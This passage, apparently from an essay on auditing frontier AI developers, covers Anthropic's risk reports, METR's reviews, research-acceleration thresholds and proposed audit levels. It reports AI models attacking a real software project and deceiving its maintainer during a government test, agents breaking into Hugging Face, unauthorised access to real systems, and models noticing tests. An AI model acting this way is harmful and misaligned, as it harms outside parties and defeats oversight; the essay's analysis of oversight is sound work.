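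Anthropic first deployed such filters with a model it released in May 2025, four months after it announced the certificate, so the gap arose in a company with a certified management system. This doesn't mean that Schellman did a poor job, since an auditor who samples records could easily miss one route to the model and may have had no reason to look at contractors. But a customer who took the certificate as evidence that the filters were on everywhere would have been wrong for eleven months.

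The framework worked better here, because Anthropic had to write a risk report and disclosed its mistake in it. The report was 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. The company also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, those pursuing aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". A company that only wanted to look safe would probably have disclosed less. Still, readers had relied on the February verdict for about six months before Anthropic corrected it.

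### What METR was allowed to see

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since a pilot in October 2025, when it examined the company's case that its models were unlikely to sabotage its work (METR, 2025). In May 2026, METR was much more critical of the part of the February report on automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and poorly worded to provide much evidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

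METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model could not automate research in any important field. Anthropic had reached the right conclusion from inadequate evidence. METR noted in an updated review that the company had relied substantially on non-public evidence, so someone reading only the public report could not easily have discovered that the evidence was inadequate.

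The three reviews that followed differed greatly in how much access the reviewers had. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as "relatively lightweight". The deepest review was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

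| Published in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September: Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit the summary |
| October: misalignment | The internal version of the August risk report | Could redact or veto the review, but redacted nothing |
| November: acceleration | Eleven weeks with internal data, and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information, and redacted most of the key evidence |

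According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Not being paid removes the usual conflict of interest between an auditor and a paying client. But METR needs access to do its work, and a company that dislikes a review can offer less access next time.

### Twice as fast, or nearly

The November assessment covered how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. This matters because when a company's models help build their successors, the company may have less and less time to find out whether each new model is dangerous.

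*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two parts of Anthropic's threshold. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI, not just from more computing power.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a confidential version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true factor above two "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

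The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was. The 1.5% gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

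By October, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, which in METR's main analysis was rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR thought AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain.

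These figures are not enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of exactly two. The baselines also differ. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year on average, but by 12 in its best sustained period. A rise of 19 points would then be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the best. Anthropic's policy uses the comparison with the best period. Anthropic makes the determination itself and has to use judgement.

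Doubling the pace of overall progress is also a bigger change than it may sound. Cotra points out that progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the boost to labour has to be the square of the boost to algorithms, or about four to nine times. Staff told METR in informal polls that they were about 12 times faster at their own work, which is weak evidence but consistent with a doubling of overall progress.

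Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the redacted evidence, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before it told investors this, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this too. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, because the published assessment concerns a single model and the statement to investors concerns the direction of the company's research.

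Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR access and then reaching a conclusion it could have avoided for longer. But outsiders still cannot check the reasoning. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. METR had kept the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that they have to trust METR on much of its review.

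### A test that went onto the live internet

None of this work would have revealed how Claude Mythos 5 behaved in a July 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and was running it without its usual cyber safeguards. The test is therefore poor evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour.

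The incident is better evidence about what restrains the model once the safeguards are off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the attacks. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. A developer that only questioned its model about right and wrong would often have got a reassuring answer.

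Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. They also stated more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to tell how much their behaviour would improve outside one.

Anthropic partly blamed poor operational security for this incident and for three others in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. It also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both faults it had described in earlier documents. In October it called the conduct in the institute's test "a severe form of dishonesty".

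An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could have checked that Anthropic had a procedure for dealing with such incidents, and METR could have judged whether the company's account of its models' faults was complete. Only a test could show what the model would do. This test did so partly because the institute let the model act on real systems, and most testers would rightly be reluctant to do the same.

### OpenAI's framework, and its wording

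OpenAI's framework also covers AI that accelerates AI research, but with different thresholds from Anthropic's. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. One way to reach the "Critical" level is for the company to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. A company moving at twice its old speed could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold and be far from OpenAI's highest one, so news that a developer has "crossed a threshold" is hard to interpret without the definition.

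Definitions also matter under SB 53 because the law requires companies to follow their own published frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity skills. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods.

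OpenAI may well be right about what it meant, but it wrote the ambiguous passage. A law that enforces companies' own promises gives them a reason to make vague ones. An outside auditor could help by asking the company for a clear interpretation before a release, when nobody yet knows which reading will favour it.

OpenAI had a more serious failure in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and METR later published a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. A capability threshold would have helped little, because the immediate problem was that agents under test could reach another company's systems. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate safeguards.

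Outsiders can compare developers more fairly if one reviewer asks all of them the same questions. METR tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. As in Singapore's pilot, though, all the companies had agreed to take part.

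### Audits with different levels of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and co-authors, proposes a more regular arrangement. AVERI is a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers. The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell a quick check from a thorough one.

At level 1, auditors have limited time and access, roughly as in the best current practice. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements, and examine the whole company as well as particular systems. AVERI and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 lead towards continuous checks that would work even if the company were trying to deceive its auditors, though nobody yet knows how to do the most demanding of these checks.

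METR's November assessment had some features of level 2, such as data on unreleased models and interviews with the staff who understood it. But it covered only one question, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so the assessment relied on Anthropic's records being accurate. That is reasonable with a cooperative company, but it would not catch a dishonest one.

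Developers' first objection to deeper audits is that they could expose secrets that would help competitors. This is a good reason not to publish everything, especially secrets about how to speed up AI research, which could make the danger worse if they spread. It is a much weaker reason to keep evidence from auditors, who can read it without publishing it. The public then has to trust the auditors, but a second team could check their judgement by reading the same unredacted evidence and publishing only whether it agreed. METR's review took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, so repeating it would cost very little by a frontier developer's standards.

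Security is harder to reconcile with auditors' independence. Spies could bribe or hack anyone with access to a developer's model weights or internal data, so each auditor given access adds to the risk. Auditors can reduce this risk by working at the developer's offices, on its computers, but the developer can then see which files they open and may guess what they suspect. An auditor looking for deception would want to choose records without warning and copy them before anyone could change them, but security teams try to prevent this kind of access.

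Auditors also need to be able to displease a company without losing future access. If access is voluntary, controlling it can give the developer much the same influence over auditors as a client has by controlling the fee. A law could remove that power by requiring access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules favoured by a large company may protect it from competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full evidence.

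Amodei also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR's work at Anthropic lasted 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its findings a week later. An audit of that depth would fit into 90 days but not 60, and only if the auditors got access on the first day.
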